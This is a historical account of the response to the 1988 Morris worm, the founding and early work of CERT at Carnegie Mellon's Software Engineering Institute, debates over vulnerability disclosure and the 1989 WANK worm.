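The quickest way to protect a site was to disconnect it. The Media Lab cut itself off late on Wednesday, Livermore at 4:48 a.m. and the Ballistic Research Laboratory at 10. Boston University also cut its external links. Disconnecting kept out new copies of the worm, but it also stopped the email that people were using to send out fixes.

At 3:10 a.m., Pascal Chesnais of the Media Lab posted a notice to users of the lab's computer. He wrote that the lab would exchange no outside mail until someone found a way of killing the virus and of "telling everyone how to do it without using email". His notice was the first warning posted at MIT, but only people who used that computer would have seen it.

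Some sites shut down only their mail. Eichin pointed out that this was a poor compromise in a draft paper printed with the National Computer Security Center's proceedings. The worm could still get in through fingerd and guessed passwords, while the site stopped receiving information about either. Disconnecting also did nothing about copies already inside. MIT's Statistics Center spent much of Thursday morning trying to clean its workstations, but they kept reinfecting one another.

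Each disconnection also affected sites further along the line. The clearest case is the gateway that held up Sudduth's warning. Spafford's message, sent at 8:18 a.m. on Thursday, did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Closing the mail bridges had a similar effect on a larger scale. The bridges had been shut for nearly 11 hours when Bostic posted the fingerd fix, and they stayed shut until 11 on Friday morning, so for about half a day Milnet sites presumably had to get the fix by some other route. Scherlis noted that the bridges were closed only after the worm had spread to Milnet.

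People found other ways to share news and fixes. Usenet, a system of shared discussion groups, kept carrying news to many sites, although some disconnected from that too. The first fixes were simple enough to dictate over the telephone. Livermore handed employees a memo at its three entrance gates and described the fixes to a meeting of 300 people. Late on Thursday, Purdue confirmed an even simpler defence, which was to create a directory called "sh" in the folder where the worm tried to build a program of the same name.

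Berkeley and MIT never cut their outside connections. They could stay online because they had programmers who could keep killing new copies of the worm. Sites without such people had good reason to disconnect, but they also needed outside help the most.

### Which patch to trust

Several different fixes were circulating by Thursday. Participants in the Center's review said that recipients could not confirm who had written a fix or tell whether it contained malicious code. Systems managers were being asked to alter the program that handled all their site's mail, during an attack, based on a message that several people had often forwarded.

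Bostic sent his first fix to Spafford and to Rick Adams, of the Center for Seismic Studies, and asked them to post it wherever they thought appropriate. Adams posted it at 10:59 a.m. with one line asking people to install "this patch from Berkeley". The forwarded message showed a Berkeley address, but Sudduth had shown that morning how easily a sender could invent an address. Recipients who knew Adams or Bostic could trust the patch on that basis or phone them to check. Others could read the short change to the source code, if they had the source and understood it.

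A genuine patch could also be faulty. The first version for sites without source code blanked out the word "debug", so an empty command would switch debugging mode on. Bostic sent a correction at 11:12 a.m. A careful manager who compared the two versions would have seen Berkeley apparently contradict itself within a few hours.

Los Alamos fared worse than most sites because it had no Unix expert. Its researchers received conflicting instructions and could not tell which fixes would work, whether they were reliable or who had written them. Much of the information had passed between non-technical people before reaching anyone who could use it. The researchers said that most of it was inaccurate and that follow-up was rare. They received their first patch on Thursday evening by their own account, or at 3 p.m. by the Center's chronology.

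The experts, too, had trouble confirming who they were talking to. When the MIT group rang Bostic's number at Berkeley at 5:45 on Friday morning to exchange code, someone else answered and suspected that the call came from the attacker. The group offered a number that he could check in the network's public directory, but he never called back. No hostile patch seems to have circulated, so all this mainly caused delay. An attacker who had prepared a false fix in advance could probably have got some sites to install it.

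### What the government did

At DARPA, Scherlis and his colleague Stephen Squires took calls and passed on information. Claims Journal, an insurance publication that interviewed Scherlis more than 25 years later, reported that the two men answered queries and coordinated the work at Berkeley and MIT for 72 hours. In their memorandum of 8 November, they claimed only that DARPA helped groups to communicate, tracked the situation and kept the appropriate people informed. In their hour-by-hour account of MIT, Eichin and Rochlis mention several calls to Berkeley and one to NASA, but none to or from DARPA. DARPA therefore seems to have relayed information rather than coordinated the work. The worm also infected the agency's own machines, at about midnight on Wednesday. Staff cut the network connections during the night, and the machines were back in service within 18 hours.

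The National Computer Security Center asked Livermore for a copy of the worm at 10:28 on Thursday morning, nearly four hours after Stoll's call. Berkeley had published its first fix by then, and the chronology lists no fix from the Center. The Center did more in the following week, when it gathered the people involved for its review and Myers traced the tests at Cornell.

It also annoyed some of them. On 9 November Rich Kulawiec of Purdue published a tool for translating the worm's machine code, along with the partly readable text it produced. Center staff telephoned several people at Purdue to get the text removed. The matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. The MIT group had some sympathy with the aim, since it was keeping its own, much fuller reconstruction private. But it thought the Center had picked the wrong target, because any infected site could easily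 have produced the same text. Rumours about the file then helped convince reporters that a second outbreak had brought down the network.

At 10 a.m. on Thursday, Energy Department headquarters advised its seven Arpanet hosts to leave the network. No other civilian agency came closer to directing the response, but the chronology describes this only as advice, and Livermore had disconnected on its own initiative five hours earlier. The most forceful government action was closing the mail bridges, which the Defense Communications Agency could order because it ran Milnet. Each agency acted on the part of the network it controlled or paid for, and none tried to direct the response as a whole.

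### Why the experts succeeded, and whom they missed

Participants in the review credited the rapid recovery to the "old boy network" of computer scientists rather than to government staff. These scientists had worked on the same software for years and knew one another's abilities. When the MIT group telephoned Milo Medin at NASA on Thursday afternoon, he told them what the worm did and referred them to Berkeley. Livermore's six-person team learned by telephone that Berkeley was working on a fix. Several Unix experts happened to be in Berkeley for a workshop and joined the analysis. By Thursday evening Spafford had turned his list of correspondents into a mailing list called *phage*, which eventually had over 300 members. Eichin and Rochlis found it invaluable because it included many of the right people and kept working through the outages.

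Access to source code mattered just as much, because it let Berkeley's programmers change sendmail and test the result without waiting for a vendor. MIT also had the source code for fingerd, and Sommerfeld used it to confirm his guess. He wrote a harmless program that used the same flaw to send back the word "Bozo!".

The experts could also capture the worm and analyze it. Every infected machine held a running copy, and some mail programs rejected the worm's message and returned it to the sending site with the source code of the first-stage program inside. Two MIT students copied the main program from a running machine on Thursday and could read most of its hidden text by 9 p.m. After midnight, Eichin divided the program into routines and assigned them to different people. Others released the worm on a small isolated network and watched what it attacked. MIT finished its reconstruction at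 about 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley at about 9.

This analysis came too late to shape the main fixes, which Bostic had already posted. It was useful mainly because many people feared that the worm was secretly altering files while they tried to remove it. By noon on Friday the MIT group could say that the worm had not destroyed any data or tried to. The two teams had largely duplicated each other's work. They had agreed at 2:20 a.m. to exchange code, but the Berkeley programmers would not stop to collect their work so far.

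The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) said the department had avoided a major catastrophe because of the efforts of "a few talented people" and the specific nature of the worm. The second reason deserves at least as much weight. The worm overloaded machines, so people noticed it within hours, and by 4 a.m. on Thursday the congestion it caused was slowing its spread. It also left enough of the network running to carry the fixes. Participants in the review thought that if the network had gone down, there would have been no way to coordinate the work or distribute patches.

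The informal network served its own members far better than everyone else. Many administrators learned of the worm from newspapers or television, according to Spafford, and more than three weeks later some sites had still not reconnected because they doubted the security of their systems. GAO heard that several vendors had still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd more than a month after the incident. In early December, traffic monitors were still recording the worm's attempts to infect new machines.

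## How the Computer Emergency Response Team was founded

Planning the response to future attacks began within a week of the worm's release. On 8 November, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires sent DARPA's director their memorandum on the incident, which proposed a national response team. Participants in the National Computer Security Center's review met the same day and drew up their own recommendations. Six days later, a group of senior defence officials produced a third plan. All three plans called for a national body with federal agencies in a leading role. Meanwhile, DARPA opened a small office at Carnegie Mellon University and described it as a prototype.

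### A national team with rotating experts

Scherlis and Squires called their proposed body the National Computer Infection Action Team (NCIAT). Besides checking rumours of viruses, it would coordinate the response to an acute attack and give people a place to discuss prevention, perhaps through publications. It would serve defence and civilian researchers, and begin with the Internet.

The team would have three levels. At the top, an Executive Group "at the level of flag officers" (generals and admirals) would have enough authority and access to permit a fast response. An Action Group would provide working support inside the government. Both would draw members from the armed services, the NSA, NIST, NSF, the FBI and other agencies. Below them, an Associates Group would consist of elite systems programmers from industry, government and research. Scherlis and Squires called this group "the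 heart of the NCIAT".

Associates would serve limited terms, with new ones formally selected each year. Scherlis and Squires wanted the appointment to be a mark of distinction for a senior programmer, and thought rotation would keep the group representative of the community. Former Associates would still give advice but would not have to respond as quickly. People would contact the team mainly through an Associate, in an emergency or otherwise. The plan would have given official standing to the kind of people who had just removed the worm.

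A small core staff would handle routine work and maintain a database of experts and contacts. The team would also have a well-known electronic mailbox, a toll-free telephone number and two computers. One computer would be on the Internet. The other would connect only to the first, through a protected interface, and people could dial into it if the Internet was damaged or unavailable. The same equipment would help authenticate emergency messages. These features addressed problems from the previous week, when sites that disconnected had lost access to fixes and managers could not tell who had written the patches they received.

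Scherlis and Squires did not say which organisation would run the team, what it would cost or what hours it would work. The requirement for staff to be on duty around the clock came from the defence officials who met on 14 November, though Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, attributed it to Scherlis and Squires decades later.

At the end of the memorandum, Scherlis and Squires warned that any formal mechanism had to be "at least as efficient" as the "informal open process", which they said had removed the worm quickly. This would require clear channels of communication, trust, information flowing in both directions and, above all, "the empowerment of the best technical people available". It was an unusual standard for two officials to set for a new government body, because it allowed that having no such body might work better. It was also hard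 to apply, because the informal process had been fast for Berkeley and MIT but slow for Los Alamos. A formal team might therefore have disappointed the experts and still helped everyone else.

Scherlis and Squires also recognised that the process could not be completely open. Sites would discuss their infections and weaknesses only with people they trusted to respect their privacy. The programmers who had reconstructed the worm were still withholding the code, because it exposed flaws that many sites had not yet fixed. A response team would therefore have to spread some information as widely as possible while keeping other information secret. Scherlis and Squires expected the Associates, whom other programmers would already know and respect, to do much of this work.

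### What the security officials wanted

The National Computer Security Center's review brought together over 75 people, including representatives of the CIA, the FBI and the armed services. The agenda lists Scherlis among the people due to discuss a "government malicious code information network", so the two plans of 8 November were probably not independent. Lawrence Castro, the Center's chief of research and development, wrote in a covering memorandum that the participants had unanimously agreed on 11 recommendations. The copy in the Department of Defense file on the worm prints five:

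1. **A coordination centre.** NIST and the NSA would jointly support a place where site managers could report problems and obtain solutions. It would offer 24-hour service, but staff could respond by pager after hours. It might later become a national command centre for government and private networks.
2. **An emergency broadcast network.** A bank of telephone lines, connected to digital tape recorders, would give out patches and news of the network's condition. It would keep working if an attack brought the network down.
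3. **A response team.** The government would arrange in advance for specialists who could analyze a virus quickly. The necessary skills differed from one operating system to another and often existed only at the vendor.
4. **Ties with the "old boy network".** The computer scientists who had removed the worm were willing to help the government, but it would need their trust and their consensus.
5. **A single office for the press.** Reporters had taken up an inordinate amount of time at virtually every site, and interviews at scattered sites could lead newspapers to repeat one another's mistakes.

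The other six may have covered different subjects. According to GAO, the Center's report also recommended standards and a training programme for systems managers, neither of which is among these five.

When the Defense Department's after-action team met on 14 November, it had the DARPA memorandum and the Center's proceedings to work from. Diane Fountaine, the department's director of information systems, chaired the team. Its members included Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research; Patrick Gallagher, director of the National Computer Security Center; and officials from the Defense Communications Agency and elsewhere in the department.

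The team wanted a national centre staffed around the clock. It would have procedures for calling in key people, including network operators and investigators, and access to "executive level decision makers if necessary". It would receive reports, coordinate solutions and be able to verify the source of a correction. It would also keep an archive, have its own emergency communications and serve as the single point of contact for the press. The team suggested that the centre could be an extension of an existing organisation, such as the coordinating centre of the National Communications System, which handled telecommunications emergencies.

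The after-action team gave the National Computer Security Center and NIST the joint task of designing the centre, with technical help from DARPA. The centre would deal mainly with unclassified systems, but its designers would also work out procedures for classified networks. The team separately asked DARPA and the Defense Communications Agency to define more clearly who was responsible for the security of Arpanet and the military networks, which a coordination centre alone would not have settled.

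The officials' summary shows that DARPA had already begun work elsewhere. It recommends modelling the national centre's design on the "prototype coordination center efforts being initiated by the Software Engineering Institute for DARPA". The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon.

### The handshake, the announcement and the dates

According to Claims Journal, Fields ran into Larry Druffel, then head of the SEI, on 14 November, and the two agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh. If so, they made the agreement on the day of the after-action meeting. It is unclear whether the agreement or the meeting came first, or whether Fields told the other officials about the agreement that day.

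This account appeared more than 25 years later, but documents from the time support mid-November. Members of the after-action team cleared their summary by telephone on 18 November, so they probably knew of the SEI's work by then. However, somebody may have added the sentence about that work later, before the summary reached the Secretary of Defense's office on 5 December. GAO also dated CERT's creation to mid-November.

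DARPA and the SEI drew up a charter with nothing more than "a handshake agreement", according to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response. This account relies on an interview that the SEI recorded in 2010 with Richard Pethia, the SEI program manager who took charge of the new centre. DARPA already sponsored the SEI under an arrangement that the Air Force managed, so it could presumably assign the new task without creating an organisation or finding a new contractor.

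Intruders broke into several Internet sites, including Livermore and the Mitre Corporation, in November and December. GAO reported that they used a flaw in a file transfer program, which Berkeley had patched in October. Mitre had installed the patch on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders entered. Livermore had patched its machines that ran Berkeley's Unix but was waiting for another vendor's patch for the rest. The Defense Department said the software experts who had fought the worm also helped with an intrusion on 27 and 28 November, so the new team was not yet ready to replace the informal network.

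DARPA announced CERT on 6 December. Phreak_Accident reprinted the release, with its official number and date, in *Phrack World News*, a newsletter for hackers, along with prepared questions and answers. Officials answered the question of whether CERT was fully operational by saying that they were "in the very early stages of gathering people". They had a staff in place at the SEI but were still working out the details.

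The numbered release and the prepared answers both give the date as 6 December, but some copies of the release are dated 13 December. One copy is headed "12/13/88" and, like the original, says that DARPA (1988) announced the team "today". CERT's own staff helped to spread the later date by posting the release with that heading in October 1989. The 13th may be the day somebody copied or filed the text.

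*Communications of the ACM* and *Claims Journal* both give another figure, 72 hours. Scherlis and Squires spent that long helping sites deal with the worm, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the time it took to found CERT. The agreement came 12 days after Morris released the worm, and the announcement came 34 days after the release. *Communications of the ACM* states that CERT "was established on Nov. 14", which is reasonable as the date of the decision, but nobody has described any staff or telephone service operating that day.

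In the announcement, CERT was a community of experts across the country, and the office at the SEI was only its Coordination Center. Edward DeHart of the SEI made the same distinction in a June 1989 notice, writing that the Coordination Center "has been established" while DARPA "is creating" the team (DeHart, 1989). By his account, the team was still incomplete seven months after the worm.

### Carlucci's letters and the centre that was to follow

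The Defense Department did not regard CERT as the national centre that its officials had recommended, and drafted a separate press release saying that it "is proposing" such a centre. Under the draft, the SEI's office would support the Internet's research users and provide a prototype for "operational systems of broader scope", which the National Computer Security Center and NIST would develop. On 12 December, six days after CERT was announced, Deputy Secretary William Taft was still asking for a review of the draft.

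Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, then asked other departments for help. On 20 December he signed a letter to William Verity, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department included NIST. He wrote that he had told the National Computer Security Center to be ready to work with NIST to set up a central coordination centre quickly and publish the lessons of the worm. He asked for Verity's personal support.

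Carlucci also wrote to Attorney General Richard Thornburgh in December, saying that the Justice Department and the FBI would need to be heavily involved in deciding which investigative and legislative guidelines should accompany the centre. Any response team could face conflicting requests, because a site reporting a break-in might want a repair while an investigator might want to preserve evidence or watch the intruder. Carlucci did not suggest how the centre should choose between them.

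The Department of Defense wrote to Constance Horner, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, about awareness and training. The after-action team had wanted her office to have its report for use in future courses. Carlucci told her that the planned work had implications for training and that he had asked that her office be kept informed.

Carlucci mentioned neither CERT nor Carnegie Mellon in the three letters, although he enclosed the after-action summary, which had a sentence about the SEI. Two weeks after CERT's announcement, he was still asking for help to set up a central coordination centre. This fits DARPA's description of CERT as a prototype for other computer communities. In the prepared answers of 6 December, officials said each major community might set up its own CERT, with the National Computer Security Center and NIST coordinating among them.

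Half a year later, the national centre still did not exist. GAO reported that NIST was meeting with other agencies to develop a model that each could use for its own response centre. It listed guidance and publications from NIST and the National Computer Security Center, but no joint centre. One likely reason is that two agencies in different departments, with separate legal responsibilities, had to agree on a design, whereas DARPA had needed only the consent of an institute it already sponsored.

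### Why Carnegie Mellon

None of the documents from November and December 1988 explains why DARPA did not place CERT at the NSA or NIST. The after-action team wanted both agencies to design the national centre, and DARPA gave them the leading role in coordinating future teams, so the surviving plans show no decision to keep either agency out of incident response.

In its release, DARPA argued that no single organisation could employ experts in all the different networks, computers and operating systems, so solutions had to come from "an organized community response of experts", whom the host would support and coordinate. DARPA thought the SEI suited to this role because of its ties to the Defense Department, industry and researchers. It also described computer security as mainly a software problem, which brought the work within the SEI's mission of moving new software technology into defence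 systems.

Bridge's *CERT* (1990), an article in the SEI's own magazine, gives a similar reason, describing the institute as "uniquely positioned" among the government, industry and academic sites on the Internet. The SEI had an obvious interest in presenting itself this way, but it did belong to a university while working for the military, as few other candidates did.

If DARPA had chosen the host for its knowledge of the worm, Berkeley would have been the stronger candidate. Its programmers had written the main fixes and knew the affected version of Unix better than anyone. But Berkeley also distributed that software, so other vendors might have been reluctant to tell it about flaws in their own. That may be why DARPA passed over Berkeley, though DARPA did not give this reason.

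Speed and convenience probably played a large part in the decision, since Fields could act through an existing sponsorship and happened to meet the head of the institute. According to Claims Journal, Scherlis had worked at Carnegie Mellon before he joined DARPA. He would have known the university well, though there is no evidence that he proposed it as the host.

Later accounts put more weight on trust, but it had concerned the planners from the start. Scherlis told Communications of the ACM that the founders wanted a "safe focal point for collaboration", where institutions could share information that they might not want to make public. In a 1988 memorandum, he and Squires had already written that discussing local weaknesses required trust and respect for privacy. The participants in the Center's review had also warned that the government needed the experts' trust.

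It is harder to show that distrust of the NSA decided the matter. The Center had just annoyed people at Purdue by getting the university to delete a file about the worm, and researchers could reasonably have worried about reporting their flaws to an intelligence agency. But many of them had attended the Center's review and supported a coordination centre under the NSA and NIST. When Scherlis said of a single response team that "nobody would trust that team sufficiently", he was explaining why the founders expected many teams to form, not why they avoided the NSA.

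### Four part-time staff and a telephone

CERT's main purpose was to be "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact for computer emergencies" (quoted in Slayton and Clarke). Its other goals included making users more aware of security and helping vendors repair flaws. Because the Internet was only one of several kinds of network, the charter also provided for CERT to work with other response teams, which did not yet exist.

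CERT received its first call on the night of 6 December. Pethia recalled in Claims Journal that a federal laboratory on the West Coast had found somebody breaking into its computers. The laboratory's operators needed help finding out where the intruders were getting in and why, and the work took ten days. Pethia declined to give details and did not name the laboratory, but Livermore fits the description, since it is in California and had intruders that month.

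By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four people at the SEI to work on the project part-time. They took turns monitoring the phones and email around the clock, while much of the technical analysis went to other SEI staff or outside experts who kept more regular hours. Slayton and Clarke report that some of the original staff had no experience in computer security. Mark Zajicek had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering, and happened to be working for Pethia when CERT started. Part of his new job was to answer the phone, write down what callers told him, and pass it to someone with the right technical knowledge. Georgia Killcrece, Pethia's administrative assistant, saw how this worked, decided she could do it too, and joined.

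This was very different from the Associates Group that Scherlis and Squires had imagined. Most of CERT's first staff did not belong to the informal network that had defeated the worm, so callers could not rely on knowing them personally. Slayton and Clarke conclude that the staff's work depended on trust in CERT as an institution. That made the start difficult, since CERT was only a few days old. But the arrangement could have helped a site like Los Alamos, whose staff had known nobody to call. CERT's staff were responsible for answering the telephone and finding the right expert, a job nobody had held on 2 November.

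CERT brought in more expertise over the following months. Kenneth van Wyk, whom Spafford helped recruit, joined in June 1989. He had dealt with hackers and viruses at Lehigh University and ran a mailing list about viruses.

GAO's report that month described a five-person coordination centre that could call on over 100 computer specialists. On the day of the announcement, officials had said they intended to assemble a team of about 100, whose members would keep their ordinary jobs until needed. That number included site managers, government officials and industry contacts, so not all of the team's members could analyse a virus.

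It is unclear how firmly these people were committed. DeHart planned to seek comments on the idea of "CERT Associates", technical experts who would volunteer to help when problems occurred, at an evening session in Baltimore on 14 June 1989. The formal system of volunteers was therefore still a proposal, and GAO's hundred specialists had probably agreed informally to take a call. By March 1990 Bridge was reporting more than 600 contacts in industry, government and research. That figure covered several organisations in what was by then a wider "CERT system", so the Coordination Center's own pool of experts had not necessarily grown sixfold.

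CERT depended on DARPA for its money. Its officials expected this to continue until Internet users recognised its value and it could find other funding, which GAO reported would probably take three to five years.

### What DARPA built and what the planners had asked for

The table compares the three plans with CERT as it stood by the middle of 1989.

| | Scherlis and Squires, 8 November | Review participants, 8 November | After-action team, 14 November | CERT by mid-1989 |
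|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host body | Not named | Joint support from NIST and the NSA | Joint design by NIST and the National Computer Security Center; possibly part of an existing centre | SEI at Carnegie Mellon, with DARPA funding |
| Staffing hours | Not stated | 24-hour service, by pager after hours | Staff on duty 24 hours a day, seven days a week | 24-hour contact point; many experts in regular hours only |
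| Authority | Executive Group with enough authority for a fast response | Not stated; possible later command centre | Access to senior decision makers if necessary | Recommendations only |
| Emergency channel | Toll-free number and a dial-up computer off the Internet | Recorded telephone broadcasts of news and patches | Emergency communications of an unspecified kind | Telephone line; backup computer systems at NIST and the National Computer Security Center |
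| Access to experts | Associates with rotating appointments | Specialists arranged in advance; ties with the informal network | Contacts in industry and academia | Over 100 specialists on call; formal Associates still a proposal |
| Role with the press | None stated | Single government office for the press | Single point of contact for the press | No press contact |

CERT followed the plans most closely in providing one place to call at any hour. Other organizations handled the backup channel. NIST set up a computer system that could carry messages if Internet email failed, and the National Computer Security Center was providing another. A site cut off during an attack would have needed to know CERT's telephone number and to have learned about these systems in advance.

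DARPA also dropped the role of spokesman that both the review participants and the after-action team had wanted for the new centre. Officials said the Coordination Center had no point of contact for the press because its function was to serve users. This spared a tiny staff from the calls that had distracted people at Berkeley and MIT, but it left open who would give the public a reliable account of the next attack.

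The largest difference was in authority. CERT had no group of generals and admirals behind it, and GAO stated that it could make recommendations but had no authority. Phreak_Accident's copy of the prepared answers contains a fragment about "recommendations that will be acted upon by DoD authorities", but the question and the start of the answer are missing. The Defense Department may therefore have promised to act on CERT's advice on its own networks, though this would not have bound a university or a software company. CERT's officials knew they would have to establish credibility with Internet users before sites would act on its recommendations.

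## What CERT could do without authority, and when government named a lead

CERT could not order a site to install a patch or a vendor to write one. Its staff had to persuade people to tell strangers about their break-ins and then follow those strangers' advice. People did report break-ins, but getting them to act on a warning was harder. The number of incidents CERT recorded each year rose from six in 1988 to 137,529 in 2003. The federal government set up several response teams, but took nearly 28 years to settle which agencies would lead in a major computer attack.

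### Calls, advisories and vendors

People could reach the Coordination Center by telephone or email at any hour. According to CERT/CC (2017), a reissue of its annual report for 2003, staff gave priority to threats to the Internet's own infrastructure, such as service providers, the routers that direct traffic, and the servers that translate names into numerical addresses. They also concentrated on widespread or automated attacks, and on attacks that used new flaws, techniques or tools.

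The staff published advisories, which were public warnings with instructions, for the most serious problems. To decide whether a problem needed one, they considered how urgent it was, how much damage intruders could do, and whether a patch or other remedy existed. They sent each advisory to a mailing list and a Usenet group and posted it on CERT's website, all on the same day. In 2003 CERT published 28 advisories and 255 shorter notes on flaws that did not meet the criteria.

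Much of the work on flaws took place in private. Paul Vixie, a programmer who maintained widely used Internet software, described the usual process in a message to Bugtraq, a mailing list on security flaws (Vixie, 1994). In his account, intruders find a hole and use it until somebody notices and tells CERT. CERT tells the vendors, some of whom prepare a patch while others ignore the report. CERT then announces the hole without giving details and points people to the patches. By 2003 CERT's staff were dealing with more than 600 hardware and software developers in this way.

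CERT attributed its position to a reputation for discretion and objectivity. It kept secret the identities of organisations that confided in it, and being based at a university helped it work with commercial competitors and government agencies without favouring any of them. This was CERT's opinion of itself, but it is believable, since most sites and vendors could have stopped talking to CERT if it had betrayed them.

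CERT's reputation did not guarantee that people would act on its warnings. In 2002 it published an advisory on several serious flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through SQL Server and slowed traffic across the Internet. Many owners had evidently left their machines exposed for months after the advisory. People sometimes had less time to act. Within two weeks of publishing a 2003 advisory on flaws in a basic Windows service, CERT was receiving reports of widespread attempts to exploit them.

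An Australian team started with even less backing. According to AusCERT's *Forming an Incident Response Team* (1995), three universities in Brisbane opened it in March 1993 at their own expense, after the federal government rejected their funding application. The team "had no authority to act, it just existed". Its staff slowly won acceptance by helping sites and staying in constant contact with them, until most directors of Australia's university computer centres contributed money. From April 1994 it had a contract with the national academic network and acted with that network's authority.

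The Australian team also asked each site to register somebody the team could call at any hour. Few sites did so until the team failed to reach several of them during incidents. CERT could not have kept such a register because the sites it served were too numerous and too varied. It could publish a warning to everyone but had no way to make sure each site had received it.

### Six incidents to 137,529

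The table gives the number of incidents CERT recorded each year, using CERT's figures as reproduced in CDRinfo's *CERT/CC Statistics 1988-2004* (2004).

| Year | Incidents | Year | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6 | 1996 | 2,573 |
| 1989 | 132 | 1997 | 2,134 |
| 1990 | 252 | 1998 | 3,734 |
| 1991 | 406 | 1999 | 9,859 |
| 1992 | 773 | 2000 | 21,756 |
| 1993 | 1,334 | 2001 | 52,658 |
| 1994 | 2,340 | 2002 | 82,094 |
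| 1995 | 2,412 | 2003 | 137,529 |

The total is 319,992 reported incidents, more than two-thirds of them from the last two years. But an incident could involve one site or thousands, and some lasted more than a year. The count therefore measures how often people reported trouble to CERT, which is only loosely related to how much trouble there was.

CERT/CC's *CERT Coordination Center Statistics*, which covers the years to 1995, attributes the growth in reported incidents to the rising number of hosts, a matching rise in intrusions, and greater awareness of CERT. It says growth slowed in 1995 because other response teams were taking some of the reports, sites that CERT had helped were handling repeat incidents themselves, and staff had become better at recognising when several reports belonged to one large incident. When the number of reported incidents more than doubled in 2001, Chad Dougherty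 of CERT told Datamation that the main cause was greater awareness of what counts as an incident.

As incidents multiplied, CERT presumably gave most reports much less attention than it had given the early ones. AusCERT estimated that one full-time technician could comfortably take on one new incident a day. At that rate, a small team could easily have handled the 132 incidents of 1989, about one every three days. The incidents of 1994 would have needed six or seven technicians, and those of 2003 nearly 380.

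The telephone also became less important. Calls to the hotline peaked at 3,665 in 1994 and fell to just over 900 in 2003, while email rose from 2,869 messages in 1989 to 542,754. CERT encouraged the change because written reports contained more detail, and encryption let sites send them without fear of interception.

In 2004, CERT stopped publishing the number of incident reports it received. It explained that automated tools had made attacks so common that this number was a poor measure of their scope or effect.

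### The argument over secrecy

Some users thought that CERT protected vendors by keeping flaws secret. Vixie, answering what he called "anti-CERT sentiment" on Bugtraq, argued that CERT did a good service if it told vendors about a flaw before everybody knew of it. Replying in the same thread, Gream (1994) raised the time lag as a problem. By Vixie's account, intruders were already using the flaw when CERT heard of it, so every week of private discussion left other sites exposed without their knowledge.

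Spafford joined the exchange in May 1994 and listed the constraints on response teams. Intruders read announcements too, and a team could not know whether they all already knew about a particular flaw. Many system administrators probably had less than a year's experience with Unix, so a warning had to be usable without further help. Experts would complain about any level of detail. Some vendors were slow to repair their products, and he thought that few would work faster if the flaw became widely known.

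Spafford's last point was central to the dispute, because publishing an unrepaired flaw mostly helps intruders unless publicity speeds vendors up, in which case silence prolongs the danger. CERT eventually moved some way towards its critics. On 3 October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that from 9 October it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Staff could publish earlier or later in special circumstances, for instance if intruders were already exploiting the flaw or if the repair required changing an established technical standard.

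In a reply to critics reported by Route Fifty (2000), CERT said that people who discovered flaws often felt they had to publish them to force vendors to act, and that a responsible way of publishing would make this unnecessary. CERT acknowledged that it would now disclose flaws "that we might not have previously disclosed". Elias Levy of SecurityFocus, a company that published flaws immediately, told Government Technology that the policy was a step in the right direction. He maintained that most vendors would not fix a flaw without pressure.

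A deadline gave CERT some leverage over vendors, since it could now set a publication date and keep to it without anyone's permission. eWeek reported that CERT had issued public notes on 4 percent of the flaws it logged in 2000 and 13 percent in 2001. CERT's statistics show the share falling to about 9 percent in 2002 and 7 percent in 2003. These percentages don't show whether CERT kept its promise to publish, because many of the reports may have been duplicates, trivial, or about flaws that were already public.

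Confidential dealings caused other problems. In InternetNews' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*, David Litchfield, whose company searched for security flaws, said he had stopped reporting them to CERT because he had learned that it shared unpublished flaws with the Internet Security Alliance. This industry group paid CERT as much as $70,000 and charged its full members $25,000. CERT denied making a profit, but the arrangement let some companies pay to be warned earlier than others.

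Each additional person CERT told in advance raised the risk of a leak. eWeek's *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* describes how somebody posted three vulnerability reports to a public mailing list in March 2003, before patches were available. Only one of the flaws was already public. Another was in the Kerberos login system, and the official notice about it came two days after the leak.

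Slammer suggests that neither side had a complete solution, because a deadline could pressure a vendor to release a patch but did not make sites install it.

### The WANK worm

CERT was just over two weeks old when a worm spread across DECnet, a system for networking Digital Equipment's computers that was separate from the Internet protocols. Sisson (1989), security manager of NASA's Space Physics Analysis Network (SPAN), reported that the worm started at a university in Switzerland on 22 December 1988 and reached an estimated 6,000 machines, but that only a small percentage ran it. A similar worm in autumn 1989 was a more serious test, because by then the Energy Department also had a response team.

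On 16 October 1989, SPAN's operators told CERT that a worm was attacking machines on their network. The worm was named Worms Against Nuclear Killers, or WANK. CERT/CC (1989) explained in an advisory that the worm affected only Digital's VMS operating system and got in mainly through accounts that had no password or used the account name as the password. On machines where it gained enough privileges, it displayed an anti-nuclear banner and falsely appeared to delete users' files.

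The advisory warned that the worm was not a prank. It left accounts open for later intruders and added code to users' command files that could reopen the hole whenever somebody ran those files, so killing the worm was not enough. Each new copy quit if it found a program running under a certain name, so Kevin Oberman of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote a harmless program that ran under that name as a temporary defence.

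On 20 October, the Energy Department's Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC), also based at Livermore, put the number of infected systems at 60 to 70 in *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989). Ten days later, CIAC's *Information about a new version of the "WANK" worm* (1989) reported that a modified version had attacked over 60 sites. Both counts are far below the several thousand machines the Morris worm infected in November 1988, but the WANK worm did more to the machines it entered.

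Computer scientists at different sites analysed the worm separately. According to Slayton and Clarke, their small errors hid the fact that they were all studying the same program. Responders later said they could have acted faster if they had been able to share information "among trusted individuals". Slayton and Clarke take this from a paper by Thomas Longstaff, who was CIAC's contact for technical questions, and Eugene Schultz, so it comes from people close to the events.

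Some of the confusion is easy to understand. The worm altered its code slightly as it spread, so two sites could have captured different versions. The teams also used different names for it. CIAC called it "The W.COM Worm" in its first notice, while CERT's advisory appears as "WANK Worm On SPAN Network" in the Software Engineering Institute's *1989 CERT Advisories*. CIAC marked its notice of 20 October for official Energy Department use only, which may have made it harder for anyone elsewhere to compare results.

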